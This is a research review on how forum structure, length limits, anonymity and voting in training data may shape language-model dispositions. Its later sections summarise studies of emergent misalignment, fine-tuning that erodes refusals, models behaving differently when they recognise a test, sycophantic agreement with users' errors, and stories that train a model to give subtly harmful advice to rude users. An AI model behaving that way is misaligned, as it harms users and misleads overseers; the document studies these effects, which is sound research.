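# How the conversational structure of training data shapes a language model's dispositions

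## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, and a fair share of the text it learns from began as conversation. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large cleaned web crawl by format and found that comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of it, and question-and-answer forums another 0.8%. Besides facts and opinions, these pages contain a conversational form in which someone asks, someone else answers, and often a crowd approves or doesn't. Whether that form itself affects a model's behaviour is a fairly new question and a hard one to test.

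An encyclopaedia states in one sentence, addressed to no one in particular, that cast iron rusts in standing water. On a cookery forum, somebody asks whether a pan can soak overnight. A regular member replies that they would avoid it, mentions once spending a Sunday scrubbing off the rust, and asks what the person cooked. Two hundred readers vote the reply up. On an anonymous board, the same question gets only the reply "it rusts, genius".

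A model could learn the fact from any of these. From the forum, it could also learn to answer a question, give a reason and ask a question back. From the anonymous board, it could learn that it can give a verdict without a reason. The encyclopaedia doesn't show how to treat a questioner. The forum reply is also kinder and longer than the anonymous one, so if a model trained on a million posts of the anonymous kind turned out curt, nobody could tell from that result alone whether anonymity, rudeness or shortness had caused it.

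### How a model learns from text

Models read text as tokens. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, their account of an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, define a token as a subword that a tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) produces. A long word may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the loss

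L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The formula makes no distinction between facts and manners. If questions on some board usually meet an insult, a model lowers its loss by expecting one.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. In continual pretraining, developers train an already pretrained model in the same way on new text. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of prompts with good replies. Post-training covers everything that turns the text predictor into an assistant, including fine-tuning.

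The stage at which a model is trained on a text matters when interpreting an experiment. Users see a habit from pretraining only if it survives post-training. Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often train a finished assistant on additional text instead. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did this with posts from Twitter/X. This design shows how new text affects an existing assistant, but the same posts might have a different effect if they were mixed into the original pretraining data.

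### Conversational structure, and how much of it reaches the model

Conversational structure means the features of a source that govern exchange rather than topic. It has five parts:

- Reply links, the record of which message answers which. On Reddit they form a tree, with an opening submission at the root and comments branching below it.
- Turns and roles: who speaks when, and whether as asker, answerer, moderator or bystander.
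- Brevity, whether a platform enforces it with a character limit or its users simply expect it.
- Identity rules. People may post under a real name, under a lasting pseudonym, or under no name.
- Audience feedback, such as votes, likes and reposts.

A platform can have all of these, but a model trained on its text may be exposed to few of them. For the Reddit part of their corpus, Soldaini and colleagues discarded comments shorter than 500 characters and comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Votes therefore affect the model through selection, since they help determine which comments enter the training data. This sample would contain almost no short, unpopular replies, though Reddit is full of them. The team also had to choose how to flatten the comment tree into a file, and researchers can test the effect of that choice by experiment.

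In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) distinguishes the arrangement a writer intended from the notation a data pipeline uses to store it, and finds that no dataset card for the major open corpora records the notation. Freeburg studies headings and chapter breaks, but the point also applies to threads. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, kept only lines ending in terminal punctuation, which removed headings. The same rule would remove a line containing only a username or a vote count.

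Filters for "quality" also change how much conversation remains in the data. In the crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled, one popular filter raised the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%, and another cut it to 4.4%. So "trained on forum data" can describe quite different datasets, and unless a study describes what its files looked like, readers can't tell which parts of the structure it tested.

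### Dispositions and social norms

A disposition is a tendency in a model's behaviour that shows across many prompts, such as agreeing, asking, refusing, or answering without reasoning, so one curt reply is not evidence of a disposition. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the word for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, and calls any change in them disposition drift. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) borrow a narrower meaning from psychology, the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. The broader sense is more useful here because it includes habits that are hardly social, such as skipping the reasoning.

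A social norm is a community's unwritten expectation about how to take part, such as when to agree or how blunt to be. To detect norms, Taubenfeld and colleagues described everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and asked ten people per dilemma to choose one. When nearly all ten chose the same action, the researchers took this as a sign of a clear norm, and counted a model that leaned the other way as deviating from it. But these annotators stand in for people in general, and might not share the norms of a particular community, such as a cookery forum or an anonymous board. This limits the method here, because the claim under study is that a model can absorb a community's own norms as dispositions.

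### Four things to tell apart from structure

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one being studied, that could explain the result. Four confounds in particular affect comparisons between conversational text and other text.

People go to forums for different subjects than they look up in encyclopaedias, so a model trained on forum text might change because of the topics rather than the conversational structure. The remedy is to use the same questions, or at least the same subject areas, in both conditions. Wettig and colleagues' results suggest this is feasible. They sorted every page into one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, then measured how well one label predicts the other on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant). The result was about 0.10, so most subjects turn up in most formats. Format still has to be labelled directly, because their automatic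 clusters of similar pages followed topic (0.46) far more than format (0.13). Their format labels are also coarse. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model could not reliably tell them apart, so the label alone cannot separate a named community from an anonymous one.

Tone needs the same care, because tone alone can change a model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested this with 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewriting each chatbot reply in a warmer style with the same content. Five models fine-tuned on the warm replies gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The team also trained two of the five on cold rewrites of the same replies, and those versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to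 13 points better. The speakers, turns and subjects were the same throughout. An experiment comparing a friendly forum with a hostile board therefore has to match tone, either by rewriting posts or by choosing ones with similar scores on a sentiment classifier. Xing and colleagues did not match tone. Their short, popular posts averaged 0.175 on a negative-sentiment score, while the comparison posts averaged 0.058.

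Text length is hard to control for because brevity is itself part of conversational structure. A test of votes or anonymity should use equally long posts in both conditions, while a test of brevity should vary length and hold popularity and tone constant. Xing and colleagues ran separate tests that selected posts by length only and by popularity only, which partly separates the two effects. The length of the model's own replies can also confound the results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, so they controlled for length statistically. The effect of warmth barely shrank, to 6.99 points.

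The last confound is the drift that almost any further training causes. Refusals seem especially easy to disrupt. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on as few as 100 harmless examples and concluded that generic drift is enough to disrupt refusals substantially. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing such damage, notes that the effect recurs across families of open-weight models. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that a change came from training on forum posts in particular, because recipes or news reports might have caused it equally well.

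A neutral-text control deals with this. The experimenter trains a second copy of the same model on ordinary text for just as long, then compares the two trained copies with each other. Xing and colleagues measured a model's risk score on AdvBench, a test of harmful instructions, and found that it rose from 61.4 to 75.2 out of 100 after training on C4, which is ordinary web text. Anyone measuring from the starting model would have attributed that rise of about 14 points to the text they were studying. No text is strictly neutral, since web pages have a form of their own, but the control only has to be typical of the text the model was already trained on.

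Kaplan's design comes closest to handling everything at once. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and built the reference by fine-tuning the same model on correct answers to the same questions. Drift is then a subtraction:

drift = aligned rate of the trained model − aligned rate of the reference,

where the aligned rate is the share of replies that a classifier scored as the desired kind. Topic and amount of training cancel out. For a second dataset, on financial advice, Kaplan had another model write prudent answers that matched the risky ones in length and tone, which takes care of the remaining two. What varied was the content of the advice. A study of conversational structure would need the same discipline the other way round, with the content fixed and the form of the exchange free to change.

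### How researchers measure a disposition

The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), for example, gave the Big Five Inventory, a standard human personality test, to six models that had only been pretrained and to the post-trained version of each. It collected 27 answers per item by varying the instructions and the randomness of the output and repeating each run.

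A model's description of itself is a poor guide to what it does. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suspected that the mismatch might come from using questionnaires written for humans, and wrote one about typical chatbot behaviours, such as refusing too readily. The models' answers still had a correlation of only .09 with human ratings of their replies, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at .40. Taubenfeld and colleagues saw the same gap in advice-giving, where models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended the impulsive option. Some trait tests, including the one Xing and colleagues used, instead describe a concrete situation and ask the model to choose a response. This is an improvement, but choosing from a list is still quite different from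 writing a reply.

Harmful-request tests count how often a model refuses. They are simple to score, but small ones can miss real changes. Kaplan calculated that a set of 35 requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. The model trained on correct medical advice refused 79% of them and the unmodified model refused 87%, a difference within the noise. *SafeTune* warns against relying on any single safety benchmark, because results differ between benchmarks even within a model family. Refusal tests also miss changes in other dispositions. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused harmful requests about as often as the originals but agreed more readily with users' mistakes.

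Annotated replies come closest to measuring what "disposition" means. Researchers collect free-form answers, and people or another model label what each answer does, such as agreeing, asking, hedging or insulting. The weak point is the labeller, and Contreras found only moderate agreement between human raters and AI judges, with a correlation of .51. Labelling is more reliable when the question is narrower. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge to match each reply to one of two actions written in advance, and it agreed with their own labels on all 100 replies they checked.

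The test conditions also matter. Kaplan took one model, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, and had it answer questions that offered it more resources or influence than its task required. Its aligned rate was about 1 point below the reference with step-by-step reasoning on, and 30 points below with reasoning off. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kaplan looked for this and found no sign that it had shaped the results, but could not rule it out.

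Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is not a disposition. A model may answer a question correctly on a test and still agree with a user who insists on a wrong answer. In the warmth experiment, four of the five models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and all five kept theirs on a set of school mathematics problems. But when users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Accuracy can still hint at a disposition, because a model that has stopped reasoning before it answers will tend to get hard questions wrong. Confirming that cause requires reading the answers.

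Many studies of training data report only accuracy. Soldaini and colleagues tested their choices by data ablation. They trained small models that differed in one decision about the data, with the same architecture and training, and compared their scores on eight benchmarks. Wettig and colleagues used nine benchmarks. Both teams worked directly with the form of online text, and their results show which forms improve a model's answers to test questions. Neither team measured whether its models had become more agreeable, blunter or more likely to reply with a question.

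## What reply rules, length limits, anonymity and votes do to human writing

If people wrote the same way wherever they posted, the form of a source would hardly matter to a model trained on it. Comparing platforms is a weak test of whether form affects writing, because different people choose different platforms. Better evidence comes from sites that changed one rule and from experiments that assigned votes at random.

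A rule can change how people write, so that the same person posts something different under it. It can also change the selection of posts, because different people post or the site displays and keeps different posts, even though each person writes as before. The resulting archives may look the same. But a developer can sample differently to counter an unwanted selection effect, whereas changes in how people write run through the whole archive.

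### One documentary on three platforms

Wallin (2025), in *Incentives of platform design*, compared nine conversations about *The Game Changers*, a documentary in favour of plant-based diets, on the anonymous board 4chan, Twitter/X and YouTube. Users were antagonistic on all three. On 4chan they debated, and informal hierarchies formed within the board's own subculture, which Wallin attributes to anonymity. On Twitter and YouTube the hierarchies were more structured and people looked more for validation, which Wallin attributes to the features that connect users in networks. Wallin argues that antagonism grows wherever a design lets users gain status and set themselves apart, and rejects the idea that anonymity alone produces hostility.

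Wallin's nine conversations can illustrate this difference but can't establish its cause. They were on the same subject but involved different people, and someone who likes 4chan may write that way anywhere. Platform styles also change over time. *Veiled conspiracism* (Buehling et al., 2025) found that the language of conspiracy talk differed vastly between platforms, but that the styles of Twitter and 4chan converged. A shared identity rule can't explain that convergence, because the two platforms have different rules.

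### How a site displays replies

Until late 2012, the Guardian's website listed readers' comments in order of posting, so a reply could appear far below the comment it answered. The newspaper then began indenting replies under the top-level comment, hiding all but the first few until a reader expanded them. Notifications, pseudonyms and the way to post a reply stayed the same. *Threading is Sticky* (Budak, Garrett et al., 2017) analysed 1.25 million comments from the months around the switch. Just before the switch, about 38% of comments were replies, and over the next 50 days that share rose by about one percentage point every four days.

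By contrast, reciprocity, the extent to which people answer those who answer them, fell at once from about 0.43 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was probably because a reply to a top-level comment with few answers would show on the page, while an answer to a reply might be hidden, so commenters who wanted readers did better to start a new exchange than to continue an old one. Civility didn't change on any of three measures: comments that moderators deleted, words in capitals, and swearing.

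A Spanish social news site, Menéame, got the opposite result for reciprocity. In January 2015 it replaced a chronological list with a fully nested tree in which nothing was hidden for length. Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner (2017), in *To Thread or Not to Thread*, studied 5.4 million comments from 2011 to 2015 and found that reciprocity jumped at the switch by about 0.02, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and then grew faster than before. They also modelled how a thread grows, one comment at a time. In their model, the chance that a new comment answers an existing comment j is proportional to

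α × (replies j already has) + τ^(age of j) + β × (1 if j is the opening post) + κ × (1 if j is a reply to the new comment's author).

Aragón and colleagues fitted the model month by month and found that all four parameters rose when the display changed, κ most noticeably. The rise in κ means that users became more likely to reply to people who had replied to them. The rise in τ means that older comments kept attracting replies for longer.

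Neither study had an unchanged site to compare with, although the Guardian's environment section switched three weeks before the others, which makes an outside event a less likely cause. After both sites introduced threading, people talked back and forth less on one and more on the other. An archive of single replies would give a model quite different examples of how to continue a conversation than an archive of long exchanges. The Guardian case is also useful because the pattern of replies changed while the measured tone did not.

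### Length limits

On 7 November 2017, Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in most languages. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022) used a 1% sample of all tweets to study cramming, which means squeezing a message to fit the limit. Tweet lengths mostly follow a smooth curve, and cramming appears as a bulge just below the limit. Before the change, it affected 18.35% of tweets from the website and 9.06% of those from mobile devices. Afterwards, at the new limit, it affected 6.88% and 2.55%. The most common length, between 25 and 30 characters, didn't change, so people kept tweets short out of habit as well as because of the limit.

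Gligorić and colleagues then compared English tweets of equal length from before and after the limit changed. A 140-character tweet filled the old limit but left plenty of room under the new one. Under the old limit, such tweets were less likely to contain fillers, swear words, adverbs, conjunctions, or the pronouns "I" and "you". Verbs and negations were equally common in both periods. People had kept the claim and cut words that qualify it, connect it to something else or address the reader. Matching two datasets on text length would therefore not remove the effect of a length limit.

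The change affected argument and tone too. Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), in *Brevity is the soul of Twitter*, ran automatic classifiers on 358,242 replies to US politicians from January 2017 to March 2018. With more room, people wrote less abuse, were more polite and more often did something constructive, such as checking a fact or proposing a solution. But they also showed less empathy and less respect for other people's views. In a general-audience summary for Good Authority, *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*, the researchers add that replies more often justified an opinion, usually with a link. They describe the effects as small, a shift of a little over 1% in the average quality of discussion. Because politeness rose while empathy fell, an experiment that matches posts on a single sentiment score could miss a real difference in tone.

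Twitter's own figures look larger. 9to5Mac's *280 character limit has made Twitter users more polite* (2018) reports that 54% more messages contained "please" and 36% fewer contained "gr8". The rise in "please" is weak evidence of better manners, because longer tweets have room for more words of every kind. The drop in "gr8" is stronger evidence, since extra room alone should not make an abbreviation rarer.

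### Anonymity and lasting pseudonyms

People use "anonymous" both for someone with a throwaway name and for someone known by the same invented name for ten years. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, distinguish these cases by durability and connectedness. Durability is how hard it is to drop a name and take another, and connectedness is how far a comment follows its writer into other settings, such as family or work. Throwaway names have little of either, lasting pseudonyms are durable but not connected, and real names are both.

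The Huffington Post tried three policies on commenters' identities within two years. Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily open another account, and trolls ran several at once. The site then made new users verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still appear under an invented name. In June 2014 it moved commenting to Facebook itself, which showed people's Facebook names and pictures beside their comments.

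Moore and colleagues scored more than 45 million comments for cognitive complexity. Long words and words that tend to accompany reasoning, such as "because" and "perhaps", raise the score, while negations and words of certainty, such as "absolutely", lower it. Scores rose when the site introduced lasting pseudonyms and fell when it introduced real names.

The number of commenters had also dropped sharply, so the rise might only have reflected trolls leaving. The researchers therefore followed 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. Their scores rose by 0.24 at the switch, about as much as the site-wide pattern suggested, so most of the effect seems to come from people writing differently. For comparison, an earlier study of the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers.

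The evidence on real names is more limited. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through the second change, all of whom had already used their Facebook picture on the site. Their scores also fell, but many of them were presumably recognisable already, so showing their names may not explain the drop. Moore and colleagues suggest that scores fell because comments could now reach friends and relatives, with whom people argue less than with strangers on a news site. They also warn that moderation may have changed during the same months.

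A complex, well-reasoned comment can still be rude. Budak and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 42 million Huffington Post comments, in which offensive words fell by 18% after the site ended anonymous posting. Unlike the test with returning users, that figure doesn't separate people who became politer from people who left. They also cite a 2012 comparison of South Korean news sites that required users to identify themselves with sites that made it optional. Optional identification reduced profanity more than compulsory identification did, especially among the heaviest commenters. It is therefore important to know whether a dataset's writers had a name whose reputation they wanted to protect, and a label such as "anonymous forum" leaves that out.

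### Votes and ranking

Comments may attract votes because they already have some, as well as because they are good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated these effects in *Social Influence Bias*, using a randomised experiment on a social news site. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site resembled Reddit, and the team randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial positive rating made later users 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final score by 25%. Later users tended to correct artificial negative ratings. The size of the positive effect depended on the topic.

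If people vote on Reddit much as they did in this experiment, a minimum score such as the one Soldaini and colleagues set keeps some comments because someone happened to upvote them early, and drops others of the same quality.

Feed ranking selects posts on a much larger scale. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed, which favours posts that a user is likely to react to, with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they asked 806 users about the top ten tweets from each of their two feeds. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users said they wanted the political tweets from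 the engagement feed less than those from the chronological feed.

The algorithm only chose among existing tweets. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what users say they want instead of by clicks might therefore replace a slant toward anger with a slant toward the reader's own side.

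Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied the ranking on X, which gives particular weight to how likely a user is to reply (Stanford, 2026). They found that it favours posts that provoke anger, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Northwestern's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) summarises research in which a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

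It is harder to establish from these studies whether feedback also changes what people write. Milli and colleagues note that users may learn to write what the ranking rewards. Hostility would then spread into the chronological feed too, and their comparison would understate the full effect. They couldn't test this because they looked at a single point in time. The Guardian study offers indirect evidence. Newcomers who received a reply were more likely to comment again, so replies influenced who stayed to write the rest of the archive. The drop in reciprocity also fits the idea that people write where others will see them.

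### What this means for training data

Conversational structure is correlated with topic and tone even before anyone collects a dataset. In the earlier Huffington Post analysis, the end of anonymous posting cut comments on world news by 88% but comments on parenting by only about half, so the identity rule changed the archive's mix of topics. On Twitter, Gligorić and colleagues found that tweets near the old limit were disproportionately about work, money, religion and death, and less often about food, family or friends, so sorting tweets by length also sorts them by subject. In *From Niche to Mainstream*, Nudo, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) examined six platforms over 33 years and found that smaller ones had longer-lasting exchanges, so a small forum and a huge one may differ because of size alone.

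This complicates the advice to match conditions on topic and tone. If throwaway names make people ruder, anonymity could affect a model partly through that rudeness, and matching on tone removes this effect. A matched experiment tests whether the form of exchange has an effect of its own. A developer deciding whether to add an anonymous board to a training set needs the unmatched result, because the model will be trained on the rudeness too.

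Filtering training data by popularity also requires care. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news organisations and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. A sample of the most-shared posts would therefore exaggerate how much these accounts write about their opponents, and a model trained on it might pick up a habit that is much less common in the full set of posts.

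Other habits, such as reciprocity and Reddit users' readiness to agree with offensive comments, exist only in how one message relates to another. A corpus that stores every comment as a separate document may contain both an offensive comment and the reply "so true", but it doesn't record that one was a reply to the other.

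## Theory: how a model could learn a community's habits from its text

Suppose a corpus keeps an offensive comment and the reply "so true" together and in order. A model trained on the pair might learn only that this phrase tends to follow such comments. It might also learn that people in this community readily agree with each other, and so predict agreement in threads on unrelated topics. Only this broader learning would turn the community's norm into a disposition of the model.

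The persona account is the most developed explanation of how a model could learn a community's habits from its text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. According to this account, a model predicts text partly by inferring what sort of speaker is writing, and further training changes what sort of speaker the assistant is.

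### Inferring the writer from the text

The training loss has no term for the writer, but a good guess about the writer makes the next token easier to predict. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopaedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors a different set, and type O authors everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by one author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles.

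The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network's own articles reflected individual authors. Of these articles, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O. A simple classifier could identify the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the author without any labels, and that representation controlled what it wrote.

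Andreas sees the same pattern in an earlier experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative.

An encyclopaedia article or a product review has one author, but a thread has several, so a model has to work out who is speaking now as well as what they are like. Conversational structure supplies much of the evidence. Usernames show where one speaker stops and whether the same person returns. If a data pipeline strips the names, five rude posts by one person look the same as one rude post each by five people. A model might then predict the text better by predicting rudeness from everyone there, which amounts to learning a community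 norm. This argument goes further than Andreas's evidence, since both experiments concerned single authors.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about the assistant

A model can predict a rude speaker without being a rude assistant. The same network can continue a cruel post in one document and a patient explanation in the next, and Andreas notes that such a model has no consistent beliefs. Something must therefore determine which speaker the model imitates when a user types a question.

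In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating its participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. They propose that a model therefore learns a large repertoire of characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They do not claim that the idea is new, and Andreas and others had been discussing it since 2022.

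Stated formally, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence. Pretraining leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. When developers train the model to give reply y to prompt x, the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y gain weight and the others lose it. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) × p(persona).

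The result is a distribution, so the prompt and chance still affect which version of the Assistant a user gets. Marks and colleagues don't claim that this explains everything an assistant does, or that post-training teaches no new skills.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer fine-tunes an assistant on forum replies that only two kinds of speaker could have written: a patient helper or a dismissive regular. Before fine-tuning, the model assigns the dismissive regular a probability of 10%. The dismissive regular writes a curt, unhedged reply 80% of the time, and the patient helper does so 20% of the time. Each curt reply multiplies the odds of the dismissive regular by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. One such reply raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%.

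Now suppose the replies come from a platform with a tight character limit, where even a patient helper is curt 70% of the time. Each curt reply then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

| Curt replies in training | Probability of the dismissive regular, no length limit | Probability of the dismissive regular, tight length limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 11% |
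| 2 | 64% | 13% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 4 | 97% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 18% |

The difference carries over to a chat window, which has no character limit. The chance of a curt reply there is 26% before training. Training on five curt replies from the unrestricted forum raises it to 79%, while five from the restricted platform raise it only to 31%, because the character limit explains most of their curtness.

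A model can learn that a platform's limit caused a habit only if it has some sign that the limit applied, such as the layout of the posts or a label naming the source. If a pipeline removes those signs, the model could mistake the habit for a trait of the people who wrote the posts.

The calculation simplifies real training. It treats five replies as independent evidence about one speaker, though they may come from five people. It also uses Bayes' rule, which gradient descent need not follow when it adjusts the model's weights. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to claim that fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the model already had.

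They also report a result that is hard to explain through the Assistant character alone. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user offered it one of its preferred tasks if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50% across many versions of this test. Post-training concentrates on the assistant's turns, but it also changed how the model wrote the user's turn.

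### Emergent misalignment

Much of the support for the persona account comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by fine-tuning assistants to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful and toxic answers to questions unrelated to code, as Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

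Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give each reply. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, or at least hostile to the user, while someone who writes flawed code on request is just being helpful. They compare the second case to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. The change in character need not be harmful. They cite a model trained to use archaic bird names that began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying there were 38 US states.

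The security-course control is especially relevant to conversational structure because it kept the replies fixed and changed only the messages they answered. To see what a model would learn from each version, Giordani compared gradients, the directions in which each example would push the model's weights. Gradients were often similar within a dataset but often unrelated or opposed between the two datasets, even though the replies were identical. A corpus that separates replies from the messages they answer loses the information that caused this difference.

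### Traits inside the model

If models represent kinds of speaker, researchers should be able to find those representations. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions.

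For each trait, they described a character who had it and a character who had the opposite, and let the model continue both descriptions. They kept the continuations that a judge model rated as coherent and in character, and averaged the activations over each set. The persona vector is the difference:

v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite).

To test whether the vector affects the trait, they used steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it writes, and measured how much more of the trait appeared.

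Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the assistant after all of its post-training. The vectors kept changing, however, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means the same direction). Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the vectors were present in the earliest published version, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

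These results support the claim that post-training works with traits a model already represents, but they don't show which data formed those traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil appears early in training because it is simple and common online. They didn't test this by removing any source from the pretraining data. A model trained without forum text might form the same vectors from novels and news reports.

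To test whether the form of the text affects the vector, they extracted the evil vector from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and tried each version on all three kinds of text. Every combination increased the trait, although the dialogue vector's effect on narration was small and not statistically significant. The model seems to represent cruelty in much the same way in conversations and stories.

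*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* connects such representations to behaviour. In this study, researchers located a small set of directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during the fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. Random directions served as controls.

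Harmful fine-tuning probably changes a model in a more complicated way than switching on an evil character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that after such fine-tuning, a question's distance from the training data predicts how harmful the answer will be. The relationship is different when a model is prompted to play an evil character.

One hint about the role of exchange in training data comes from research described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The research traced the persona features behind emergent misalignment back to pretraining documents. An instruction-and-response structure, or phrasing typical of model-written text, appeared important for turning those features into misaligned behaviour. The finding doesn't separate the effect of the structure from that of the phrasing.

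### Traits that pass from other people to the assistant

Betley and colleagues trained models on the assistant's own replies. Forum posts are written by other people, so the persona account can explain their effect only if the assistant can also pick up traits from speakers in the training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this with short synthetic stories in which one person asks another for advice. Both stay polite in most of the stories, but in the "sabotage" stories the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper starts to give subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly.

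The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories that contained 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories, then tested it in ordinary chats about situations the stories didn't cover. With 100 sabotage stories, 1.7% of the set, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the stories were benign, the rate with rude users was 0.9%, so neither further training nor the story format explains the increase.

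A second experiment removed the trait from the dialogue. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration of their body language implied that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. The researchers then asked another model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after the stories that implied enjoyment and 16% after those that implied dislike. Even neutral stories raised the rate from the model's original 36% to 43%, so 43% is the right baseline for comparison.

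The assistant was also more likely to pick up habits from characters that resembled it. The researchers mixed stories about two types of character, each with its own quirk. When told not to do something, one type would start talking about bees and the other about crows. When one type was helpful and the other dismissive, the assistant showed the helpful type's quirk in about 50% of chats and the dismissive type's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the quirks between the types to rule out one being easier to learn. When a system prompt (a standing instruction) told the assistant to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive type's quirk more often than the helpful type's.

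Helpful and dismissive characters may differ in unintended ways, such as their place in the story, so a more controlled version of the experiment changed only the university named on a helper's belongings, such as a cup. The assistant adopted the quirk of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and that of other helpers 21.7%.

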